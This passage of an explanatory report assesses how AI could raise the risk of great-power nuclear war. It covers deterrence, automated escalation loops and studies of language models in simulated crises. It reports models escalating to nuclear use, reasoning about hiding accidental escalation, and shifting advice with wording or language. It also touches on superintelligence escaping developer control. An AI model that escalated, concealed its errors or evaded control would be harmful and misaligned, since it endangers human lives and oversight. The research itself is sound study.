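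A disarming strike would also be impossible to test. It would involve thousands of steps, and failures in sensors, missiles, software or people could ruin it. Air traffic control is also complicated, but its operators can learn from millions of flights, while a government would get only one attempt at disarming a particular rival. An AGI could run simulations, but these would rest on assumptions about the enemy that it couldn't check. Even if the chance of success were 98 percent, leaders would have no good way of knowing that.

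The rival would also respond, and could build decoys, separate its command systems more strictly from outside networks, and send orders using random codes printed on paper. If AI made it possible to see through the oceans, the great powers could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, a suggestion that Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. The rival would need only some of these measures to work, and the attacker would have to overcome them without a full rehearsal.

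A state that no longer trusted its missiles could deliver nuclear weapons by other means, some of which even a perfect defense against ballistic missiles wouldn't stop. Russia's worries about American missile defense seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo. States could also use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle weapons into a rival's territory in advance.

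Together, these points make a strong case that no government could be confident of disarming a well-prepared rival. The case is weaker if AI learns to manipulate the people in charge of the weapons. Fearon concedes he doesn't know what anyone could do about an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he suspects nuclear weapons would then be far from the biggest problem.

Fearon concludes that getting AGI first probably wouldn't bring a military advantage large enough to justify a panicked race or an attack on a rival's AI program. LawAI, a legal think tank, likewise argues that nuclear deterrence matters more in the AGI race than AGI itself. But Fearon thinks AGI could help a country seize less vital territory. For instance, China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

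Fearon expects AGI to do more harm by helping terrorists and other small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction, and by spreading distrust that weakens governments. If he is right, much of the catastrophe risk from AI may come from neither great-power war nor a misaligned takeover. War's share would then be smaller than a comparison of those two dangers alone suggests.

### Geist's argument from computer science

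Edward Geist, who co-wrote RAND's 2018 study of AI and nuclear war, reaches a similar conclusion in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Herbert Lin summarizes Geist's reasoning in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025). Military leaders have long expected better sensors and computers to reveal everything on the battlefield. In 1996, the head of the US Air Force predicted that early in the 21st century it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. Geist thinks such predictions keep failing for reasons that better technology won't remove.

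One reason is that data can be wrong, either because a sensor is faulty or because an enemy has planted false information. Collecting more data doesn't solve this, because an analyst still has to decide which data to believe, and the data that might settle the question could also be unreliable.

The other reason is computational complexity, or how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. In a simplified example, sensors detect 100 objects, each of which could be a real launcher or a decoy. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to check them all, and each extra object would double the time. New data can rule out some combinations, but the computer also has to reconcile it with earlier data, and a launcher may have moved long before the computer finishes.

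Lin describes two ways around these limits. The limits apply to the hardest possible cases, and the cases a commander faces may be much easier. A computer can also compute an approximate answer, which often takes far less work than finding the best one.

These shortcuts would help an ordinary army more than a state attempting a disarming strike. A commander in a conventional battle can do well by finding most of the enemy's tanks, but if an approximate answer misses a few nuclear launchers, the attacker could lose its cities. The defender will also try to make its launchers as hard to find as possible. It knows its own forces better than the attacker does and can test its countermeasures against simulated attacks, so Geist expects AI to help the defender more than the attacker.

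His argument is therefore a reason to think a state is unlikely to have complete information about its enemy's forces, but it doesn't prove that a disarming strike is impossible. A careless enemy might leave its launchers easy to find. A country with a few dozen launchers and no submarines at sea would also be much easier to disarm than Russia or the United States.

### Whether superintelligence would change the answer

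Rendall and colleagues object that humans may be unable to judge what a superintelligence could do. They compare people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The gorillas might correctly list the limits on human strength without imagining a rifle. Fearon is skeptical of trying to define abilities that nobody can yet conceive of, but they reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people would have found it hard to imagine viruses, let alone biological warfare.

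Fearon reasonably responds that if a superintelligence can do anything physics allows, the threats one can imagine are limitless and impossible to plan against. He adds that racing to build such a system would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

Neither argument provides a probability. The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to treat Fearon's conclusion as certain, especially since his countermeasures take time. A state can't quickly redesign its submarines or command systems, and if AI progress were fast enough, a rival might find a weakness before the state could adapt. But a plan devised by a superintelligence would still need sensors, weapons and factories, which also take time to build.

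A superintelligence able to outwit every nuclear power might be just as hard for its own developers to control. Rendall and colleagues think the real question then is whether humans would still be in charge at all. So if AI becomes powerful enough to break deterrence completely, the risk of takeover will probably be high too. War's share of total AI catastrophe risk might not rise much, even though war would be more likely.

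### The danger of fearing a disarming strike

AI could weaken deterrence even if it couldn't disarm any state. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon, too, considers a strike in a crisis a greater danger than a planned attack in peacetime, because in a crisis each side may fear that the other is about to strike.

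For example, a state might expect to lose 100 if its rival attacked first, 80 if it attacked first itself, because of retaliation, and nothing if peace continued. It would do better to wait unless it thought the chance of an attack was above 80 percent. If AI helped it destroy more of its rival's weapons, so that it would lose only 30 by attacking first, it would do better to strike once the chance passed 30 percent. A loss of 30 could still be far too large for an unprovoked attack to be attractive. But the rival would know that the state now had more reason to strike, and might strike first.

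The formula for a first strike assumed that a state could stay safe by waiting, but a state in a crisis may not believe this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) finds that the logic of deterrence still applies, but that AI leaves leaders less time to decide. They may rush because they see an advantage in moving first, and if they pause to check the facts, a rival may mistake this for weakness.

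A worried state could protect its forces in ways that make war less likely, such as hiding them better. It could also prepare to launch as soon as its sensors indicated an attack, which would make a false alarm more dangerous and leave less room for human judgment. Building more weapons might restore its ability to retaliate but alarm its neighbors.

A third great power complicates all of this. Harold Trinkunas, a security scholar at Stanford, explains on the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026) that Cold War ideas about deterrence came from a rivalry between two states. If the United States built a missile defense against China, Russia might see it as a threat too. Even a successful strike on one rival would leave the other's weapons intact.

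### Arsenals and arms control in late 2026

Agreements on nuclear weapons could reduce these fears, but the great powers have fewer such agreements than they did a year ago. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without such a limit for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Lewis and Stein also mentioned reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Putin offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits while the two sides negotiated, but Trump declined. His administration wants a new agreement that includes China.

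China has about 600 warheads and the United States has 3,700, in the figures Singer uses. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026) reports Trump's claim that China could match the American arsenal within five years. To do that, China would have to add about as many warheads each year as it has now. Even a much slower expansion would make a disarming strike on China harder, provided the new warheads came with more launchers.

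On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," but set no limits on their arsenals and agreed to no steps toward limits. The Arms Control Association saw a possible opening because Xi didn't repeat China's usual position that it won't discuss arms control until the United States and Russia have made deep cuts.

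Without New START, the United States and Russia are free to respond to better tracking by building more launchers. In the earlier example, going from 50 launchers to 100 cuts the attacker's chance of complete success from 36 to 13 percent. Putting more warheads on the missiles they already have would be quicker, but it would not help the launchers survive. It would also give an attacker more reason to strike first, since each launcher it destroyed would take more warheads with it. The Arms Control Association wants the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles.

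## Whether interacting military AI systems could escalate a crisis to nuclear war

A nuclear war could also start without any government planning a first strike. If two rivals let AI systems watch each other's forces, recommend responses and carry some of them out, the systems could escalate a crisis faster than people could stop it. This could happen even if every system worked as its designers intended. It requires neither AGI nor a misaligned AI, so it could add to the risk of war even if an AI takeover were very unlikely.

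### How the feedback would work

Suppose two nuclear powers, A and B, are in a crisis over an island. A's AI system detects B's missile launchers leaving their bases. B moved them because it feared losing them, but A's system has no data on B's motives, and it raises its estimate of the chance of an attack. It recommends sending bombers to other airfields and submarines to sea. A's commanders approve, since both steps look defensive. B's system then detects the bombers leaving, raises its own estimate, and recommends putting more launchers on alert and jamming A's satellites. The jamming cuts off some of the data to A's system, which treats the loss as another sign of an attack.

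At first, officers on both sides check every recommendation. As the exchange speeds up, they have less time to check, and each side worries that a slow response will leave it exposed. Commanders may approve some kinds of response in advance. They may also stop questioning the system because it has been right so far and there is no time to review the data. By the time a president has to make the final decision, the AI systems have helped put both sides' forces on high alert, and the AI's summary describes an enemy that is preparing to attack.

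A simple model shows when such an exchange keeps escalating. Let *a* be the amount by which A raises its alert level for each unit that B raises its own, and let *b* be the same for B's response to A. After one full round, an initial increase leads to another that is *a* × *b* times as large. If both numbers are 0.9, the product is 0.81, and the increases shrink until the crisis levels off. If *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 0.9, the product is 1.08, and each side's increase is 8 percent larger than its previous one. A government can't determine the product by testing its own system, because it also depends on the rival's system, which is secret.

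Speed determines how many rounds take place before people step in. Suppose leaders take six hours to agree on a halt. If a round takes an hour, the last increase is about 1.6 times the first. If a round takes five minutes, there is time for 72 rounds, and the last increase would be about 255 times the first. In practice, the systems would reach the limit of what they were allowed to do long before that. Speed isn't dangerous in itself, because faster systems settle down sooner when the product is below 1.

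Governments could keep the risk of escalation low, for example by requiring a senior officer's approval for any move the enemy can see. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says that the military effects of AI depend more on training, doctrine and routine than on any single model, and that armed forces absorb new technology slowly. But they have already begun to adopt AI. According to the South China Morning Post, the American military used it extensively in the war with Iran.

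### The 2010 flash crash

On May 6, 2010, automated trading turned one large sale into a brief collapse of the American stock market. Federal regulators later found that an investment firm had used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the market. The program sold faster when recent trading volume was higher, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the first program sold even faster. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9 percent for the day. The market recovered most of the sudden drop within half an hour.

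People who worry about automated escalation often cite the 2010 flash crash because it could happen without any trading program malfunctioning. But the futures exchange stopped the fall by halting trading for five seconds, and other exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades. Two states at war have no authority that can halt both of their systems or undo a missile strike.

In other ways, the comparison with trading programs makes war seem too likely. The programs could make thousands of trades a minute without human approval, while bombers and submarines take hours to move and people still decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A trader who sees others selling may also profit by selling before the rest do, whereas two governments in a nuclear crisis both have a great deal to lose if the crisis continues.

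### The 1983 false alarm

Stanislav Petrov's decision on September 26, 1983 is the best-known case of a person overruling a warning system. Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov doubted that a real attack would begin with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new, and Soviet ground radar had detected nothing. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket flames.

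The Petrov case is a poor model of a feedback loop, because only one side's system was involved and American forces weren't reacting to anything the Soviets did. Petrov also had no authority to launch missiles. If he had reported an attack, his superiors could still have doubted it.

The 1983 Petrov incident helps show what makes human oversight work. Petrov could compare the satellite warning with radar data, an independent source. If an AI system had merged the two into a single assessment before he saw them, he would have had little to check it against. But a good AI system might have recognized that sunlight had triggered the warning.

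Weaker human oversight could cancel out the benefit of more accurate warning systems. As a hypothetical example, suppose an old system produces ten dangerous false alarms per decade and people fail to catch 1 percent of them, or one per century. If a new system produces a tenth as many false alarms, but people trust it so much that they fail to catch 10 percent, they still miss one per century.

### What governments have promised

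*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in some form, to keep people in control of any use of nuclear weapons. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea have not made such a promise.

Until Biden and Xi reached an agreement in Lima in November 2024, China had resisted publicly promising not to give AI control of nuclear weapons, GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports. The agreement ruled out a step that neither government was known to want. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that neither country had seemed about to hand its nuclear weapons over to AI, according to The Edge Singapore.

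Section 1638 of the US defense authorization act for 2025 put a similar principle into law. It sets a US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement that people take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It doesn't bar the use of AI for early warning or for advising the president.

In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi went further, at least by the American account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would cover conventional war as well as nuclear weapons. But the two governments reportedly published no text (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in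 Control of Military AI*, 2026), and neither has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Almost all of these promises concern the last step, the decision to use a weapon. A president who orders a launch after reading an AI system's false assessment of an attack has kept the promise. The commanders in the invented crisis kept it too, since they approved or authorized every move. Even Bessent's broader word, "involved," could describe an officer who has 30 seconds to accept a recommendation. In 2026, a false report about a Chinese ship nearly led American forces to board it. Boarding it wouldn't have broken any of these promises, since people made all the decisions.

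Governments have reasons not to promise more. Perry World House points out that they want to stay flexible while they learn what a new technology can do. A ban on AI in early warning would also give up the benefits of better detection. Rules about how governments use AI might work better than bans. A state could require a second source that doesn't depend on the same AI before it treats a warning as real, and it could agree to tell its rival when one of its systems malfunctions. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggests that the United States and China discuss AI's role in escalation, including how to handle AI errors. Telling a rival that a move was a mistake could interrupt the feedback if the rival believed it.

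### Language models in simulated crises

AI is most likely to influence a nuclear decision through early warning and advice, so researchers have tested the advice that AI systems, mostly large language models, give. Jensen and colleagues summarize two early studies, both from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had models play wargames among invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. The models in both studies are now far out of date.

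*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the experiment closest to two interacting systems. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21. Nine games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had to end within 12 to 20 turns.

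On each turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional fighting, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. The table shows how often each model reached four levels on this ladder.

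| Model | Nuclear signaling or higher | Limited nuclear use or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | Full-scale nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Press accounts differ on whether the study's most quoted figure, 95 percent, refers to nuclear threats or nuclear use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) contains both versions. The headline refers to signaling, but the text quotes Payne as saying that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of games.

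Both sides signaled in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent. Each model played 14 sides, counting a game against itself as two, for a total of 42. GPT-5.2 signaled on 13 of its 14 sides, or 93 percent, and the remaining side was the only one of the 42 that never signaled. A separate result happens to be equal. At least one side reached limited nuclear use or a higher level in 20 games, all except the one that GPT-5.2 played against itself.

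However, two of the higher levels are only threats, one to destroy major cities and the other a final warning before an all-out attack, so a side could count toward "nuclear use" without using a weapon. Payne appears to report three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these were separate games and nobody used one later, nuclear weapons were used in 17 of 21 games, or 81 percent. The 95 percent figure is therefore right for mutual nuclear signaling, and actual nuclear use occurred in between 81 and 95 percent of games.

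Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times and only once by choice. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions included a warning that the enemy might attack within hours and that whoever struck first would probably survive. The other two cases were accidents generated by the simulation. Whenever a side took a nuclear action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with one up to three levels higher. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, and the program replaced both with all-out attacks.

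The accidents are the part of the experiment most relevant to automated escalation. At least one happened in 86 percent of the games. Only the side that had an accident knew it was unintended. That side could tell its opponent or keep quiet and benefit from looking reckless, and the models' written reasoning includes plans to keep quiet for this reason.

Threats also did little to slow the escalation. After any nuclear action, including signaling, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight concession options, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

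How far a crisis escalated depended on which models played each other. GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself without going beyond nuclear signaling, while a game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn. This fits the simple feedback model, in which the outcome depends on both systems together. A government that tested an AI adviser against a copy of itself might therefore learn little about how a crisis with a rival's system would go.

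### When models only give advice

Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI tested models as advisers rather than as leaders. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about nuclear escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied which country needed advice and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models.

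In the escalation scenarios, each model had to choose among recommending no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear force. The two nuclear options made up between 8 percent of answers, for ERNIE, and 23 percent, for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these nuclear recommendations were threats. Every model recommended nuclear force in under 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

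All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, even though only the order of the options changed. On 24 percent of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers asking the same question could therefore get very different advice. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of cases.

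The share of nuclear answers also varied with the country being advised. Across all eight models, it was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution against calling this a bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some rely on early nuclear threats. But if both sides in a crisis used such models, each might receive advice that reflected its own reputation.

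The language of the prompt can also change a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the final round of a fictional conflict in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Launching would destroy the enemy and win the game, with no possibility of retaliation. Touchent ran each version 30 times each in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

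Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a strike in 40 percent of English runs and no Japanese runs when its side was already winning and didn't need one. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese runs. When its side was about to lose, language made little difference. Two other Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese in at least some scenarios. The other five models launched most of the time in every language.

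Touchent then separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the scenario in which its side was winning. With an English prompt, the model launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Poor translation can't explain the drop, since the prompt was in English both times. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often mentioned lives and moral costs, which the prompt never did. The launch rate had been only 40 percent without any instruction about how to reason, so the instruction to reason in English more than doubled it, even though the model would probably have used English anyway.

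### Why the results differ

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, and its behavior ranged from almost never using nuclear weapons to always using them. Differences between models therefore can't fully explain why the studies' results differ.

| Experiment | Situation | GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advice on a single decision | under 2% of answers |
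| Payne | Long game with no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Game with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Last move, no retaliation, in English | 100% of runs |

(Payne's figures include the threats that count as higher levels on the ladder.)

Part of the gap arises because Payne counted games, each of which gave two players many chances to use a nuclear weapon, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Games with a deadline averaged about 11 turns, or 22 decisions. If each decision had a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, at least one side would use a weapon in about 36 percent of such games, which is still far below 81 percent.

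The rules explain much of the rest. In Payne's game, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Threats to destroy cities had their full effect only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. An all-out attack ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn, so a surprise attack could succeed. Between real powers with second-strike forces, such an attack would bring retaliation. Touchent removed retaliation and told the models that their leaders expected them to win, whereas the scenarios by Jensen and colleagues had no score.

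GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline, often because it escalated sharply near the end. A losing player has nothing to gain from restraint on a last turn that decides the game. Real crises rarely have a known final turn, but a leader who expects to lose missiles within minutes may feel similar pressure to escalate. In the benchmark, by contrast, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear answers by only about 4 percentage points.

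### What simulated crises can show

None of these results estimates how often a real government would use nuclear weapons. Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and a model playing a president doesn't risk losing a city. Some models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game, which may have encouraged the models to treat it as a game. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their study can't show whether a model that makes nuclear threats in 20 percent of its answers is more aggressive than the experts who would otherwise give the advice.

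The experiments are more informative about reliability. If wording, language or chance can reverse a recommendation, one reassuring test is weak evidence that a system is safe. A company that tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's open-ended games might have concluded that it was too cautious to be dangerous. Newer models may behave differently, which is also a reason to repeat the tests, since a government might replace its AI adviser every few months.

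To estimate how much AI advice adds to the risk of war, one would also need to know how much leaders rely on it:

Added wars = number of crises × share in which AI advice decides the outcome × change in the chance of nuclear war

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten serious nuclear crises in a century, that AI advice decides the outcome in 5 percent of them, and that in those it raises the chance of nuclear war by 2 percentage points. The expected number of added wars is 10 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.01, which is roughly a 1 percent chance of an added war. Under the assumptions used earlier, war would then account for about 9 percent of expected deaths from AI if the chance of a takeover were also 1 percent. If leaders came to rely on AI so much that its advice decided the outcome in half of all crises, the added risk would be about ten times as large, even if the advice got no worse.

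Experiments in which models play alone are relevant only to the last term, and only loosely, because they leave out the people who would receive the advice. Jensen and colleagues recommend studying people and models together to see whether a model's tendencies change what people decide. For example, researchers could give the same crisis to two groups of officers, one with an AI adviser and one without, and make some of the advice wrong.

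## How many people an AI-era great-power war could kill

A nuclear war would be equally deadly whether it started with bad AI advice or human misjudgment. Research on nuclear war therefore provides a baseline for the harm from AI-triggered war. AI would push the harm above that baseline only if it gave states deadlier weapons, let them build many more, or changed how they use the ones they have.

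### Blast, fire and famine

Most of the deaths in an all-out nuclear war might come from hunger rather than the explosions. Nuclear weapons that hit cities start fires, which can merge into firestorms. The heat of a firestorm can carry soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. Sunlight warms the soot, which makes it rise further. The soot spreads around the world and blocks some sunlight for years, which cools the land and ruins harvests. Scientists call the severe form of this a nuclear winter.

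In 2022, a team of climate and food scientists modeled six nuclear wars of different sizes, four of which are in the table. The first three are between India and Pakistan. In the fourth, weapons hit the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and Japan.

| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | Deaths from famine by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
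| 5 million tons | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tons | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 million tons | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tons | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, famine kills about 15 times as many people as the explosions do. The famine deaths amount to about 80 percent of the model's population of 6.7 billion, the 2010 figure, and include many people in countries that nobody attacked. Crop production falls by about 90 percent within three or four years. Even the 7 percent drop in the smallest war would be larger than any since global records began in 1961. Fishing could replace little of the loss, because wild sea fish supply only about 0.5 percent of people's calories.

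These figures depend heavily on what the survivors do. They assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain they now feed to livestock. Under those assumptions, the third war in the table, which produces 47 million tons of soot, could starve 2.5 billion people. In the same model, there would in principle be enough food for everyone after that war if people ate all of the livestock grain, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. Governments that had just fought a nuclear war would be unlikely to share food that well. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes research on "resilient foods", which could make up for some of the lost harvests, but calls for field trials under simulated nuclear winter conditions to improve the evidence.

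No row describes a war between the United States and China alone, which could involve anything from a few weapons to several thousand.

### The dispute over soot

Scientists largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much a nuclear war would put there. According to Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly predict severe cooling, while those at Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, mostly doubt it.

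Scientists have disagreed about how nuclear war would affect the climate since the 1980s. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that even a successful first strike could ruin the attacker by changing the climate. Edward Teller, a physicist at Livermore, replied that the effects were too uncertain to know. Larger studies later in the decade predicted less cooling than the most extreme forecasts, but still enough to be catastrophic.

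Ross suspects that institutional interests shape the laboratories' position, since nuclear winter would undermine a strategy that relies on a credible first strike. That is a reason to examine their work closely, but it doesn't show their results are wrong. Scientists who want disarmament have an interest in the opposite result, and Ross acknowledges real technical uncertainties.

Wildfires provide some evidence that soot can rise high enough. Fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated and lifted it as the models predict. But those fires put at most about 20,000 tons of soot there. The largest war in the table would produce 7,500 times as much, mostly from burning cities rather than forests.

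The US Congress requested the National Academies' independent review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee ran no models of its own and didn't say which camp was right. It found that the fires, their smoke and how people would respond were among the most uncertain steps. Modern cities may not burn as older ones did. A blast can put out flames, but it can also leave smoldering rubble that later starts a larger fire. Rain might remove much of the soot as it rises, but nobody knows how much.

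The National Academies also noted that some earlier studies assumed states would use their entire arsenals, though they would more likely use about half. The largest of the committee's four baseline scenarios involves 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the table's largest war. At the report's launch, the committee urged researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

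Using fewer warheads might not help much, though. In the 2022 model, a war with 500 warheads would starve almost half as many people as one with 4,400. The choice of targets may matter more. If AI helped a state find its rival's missile launchers, a first strike might hit mostly forests and empty countryside, which hold less fuel than cities. The amount of soot would then depend on the retaliation against cities.

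A United Nations panel is preparing its first study since 1988 of the effects of nuclear war, and Ross expects the panel to publish it in 2027. *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from Pugwash, an international group of scientists concerned with disarmament, describes the UN's work as part of a continuing effort to update the science.

### How famine changes war's share of the risk

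The uncertainty about soot is large enough to change how AI-triggered war compares with takeover. The following example uses invented numbers and ignores the much smaller toll of wars that stay conventional. One great-power war in four becomes an all-out nuclear war, which kills 400 million people directly, and a severe famine, if there is one, kills another 5 billion. As in the first example, AI adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a great-power war, and there is a 1 percent chance of a takeover that kills all 8 billion people.

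| Chance that an all-out nuclear war causes severe famine | Average deaths per great-power war | War's share of expected deaths from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 million | 6% |
| 10% | 225 million | 12% |
| 50% | 725 million | 31% |
| 100% | 1.35 billion | 46% |

The average of 800 million deaths used in earlier examples corresponds to a 56 percent chance of severe famine. Someone who sides with the weapons laboratories should use a much lower average, and someone who fully accepts the 2022 model should use a higher one, even if they agree on how likely AI is to cause a war.

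### Whether nuclear war could kill everyone

Killing billions of people is still very different from killing everyone. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, a pandemic or climate change, and judged that a single nuclear winter would probably not kill everyone. According to the summary in ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, RAND found that extinction caused by AI is possible but extremely difficult, and that pandemics are a bigger threat than nuclear war.

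RAND concluded that nuclear weapons would probably fail to cause human extinction even if an AI were trying to cause it. This is fairly strong evidence about war between states, because governments at war have no reason to aim for extinction, and nuclear weapons are less likely to cause it as a side effect than when used for that purpose.

But RAND's finding concerns only extinction, and a war that killed 5 billion people would not count. One critic of the report complained that the finding was hardly comforting. Another reader replied that RAND had deliberately limited itself to extinction and wasn't trying to comfort anyone about nuclear war. One of RAND's scientists, writing in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, called nuclear war and pandemics more tangible concerns than AI doom.

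A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* was less willing to dismiss extinction. In October 2026, it identified two of the 17 health threats it studied that could cause extinction this century: nuclear war followed by famine, and malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons. Anderson reports in *Is The World Ending?* (2026) that the commission's co-chair Natalia Kanem called the risk "non-zero". This doesn't contradict RAND's view, since a risk can be both unlikely and above zero.

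### Autonomous drones

Small armed drones that choose their own targets are the AI-era weapon closest to mass use. Production is the main limit on how many people they could kill. In the largest war of the 2022 model, each nuclear warhead directly kills about 82,000 people on average. If one attack drone in four killed someone, it would take about 330,000 drones to match a single warhead. Matching all 4,400 warheads would take more than 1.4 billion drones, which a country building 10 million a year would need over 140 years to produce.

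Defenses would raise these numbers. People can take shelter, and armies can use nets, guns and interceptor drones. Jamming works less well against drones that need no radio link to a pilot. Small drones also have short ranges, so an attacker would have to carry them most of the way to a distant country and protect whatever carried them.

An attacker has less to fear from using drones than from using nuclear weapons, because drones don't cause nuclear winter. The main danger is retaliation by a nuclear-armed victim. Lack of motive is usually a stronger restraint, since states fight to make an enemy give in, and killing millions of civilians is rarely the best way to do that. But a government that wanted to empty a territory and keep its buildings might prefer drones to nuclear weapons.

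AI may still lead armies to buy far more weapons. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examine how AI affects the contest between quantity and quality. They use a model from the time of World War I by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. In the model, each side loses weapons at a rate that depends on how many enemy weapons are shooting at it. A larger force has two advantages. It does more damage, and the enemy has to divide its fire among more targets. A force's strength is therefore its effectiveness per weapon times the *square* of its numbers:

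Strength = effectiveness × number²

One side has 300 advanced aircraft, each nine times as effective as one of the enemy's cheap drones. The other side has 950 drones. The strengths are:

- aircraft: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win, and about 300 of them survive if the fight continues to the end. The aircraft are nine times as effective, but that only makes up for being outnumbered three to one, so the drones have the advantage once there are more than 900 of them. Drones are the better purchase if each costs less than about a third as much as an aircraft.

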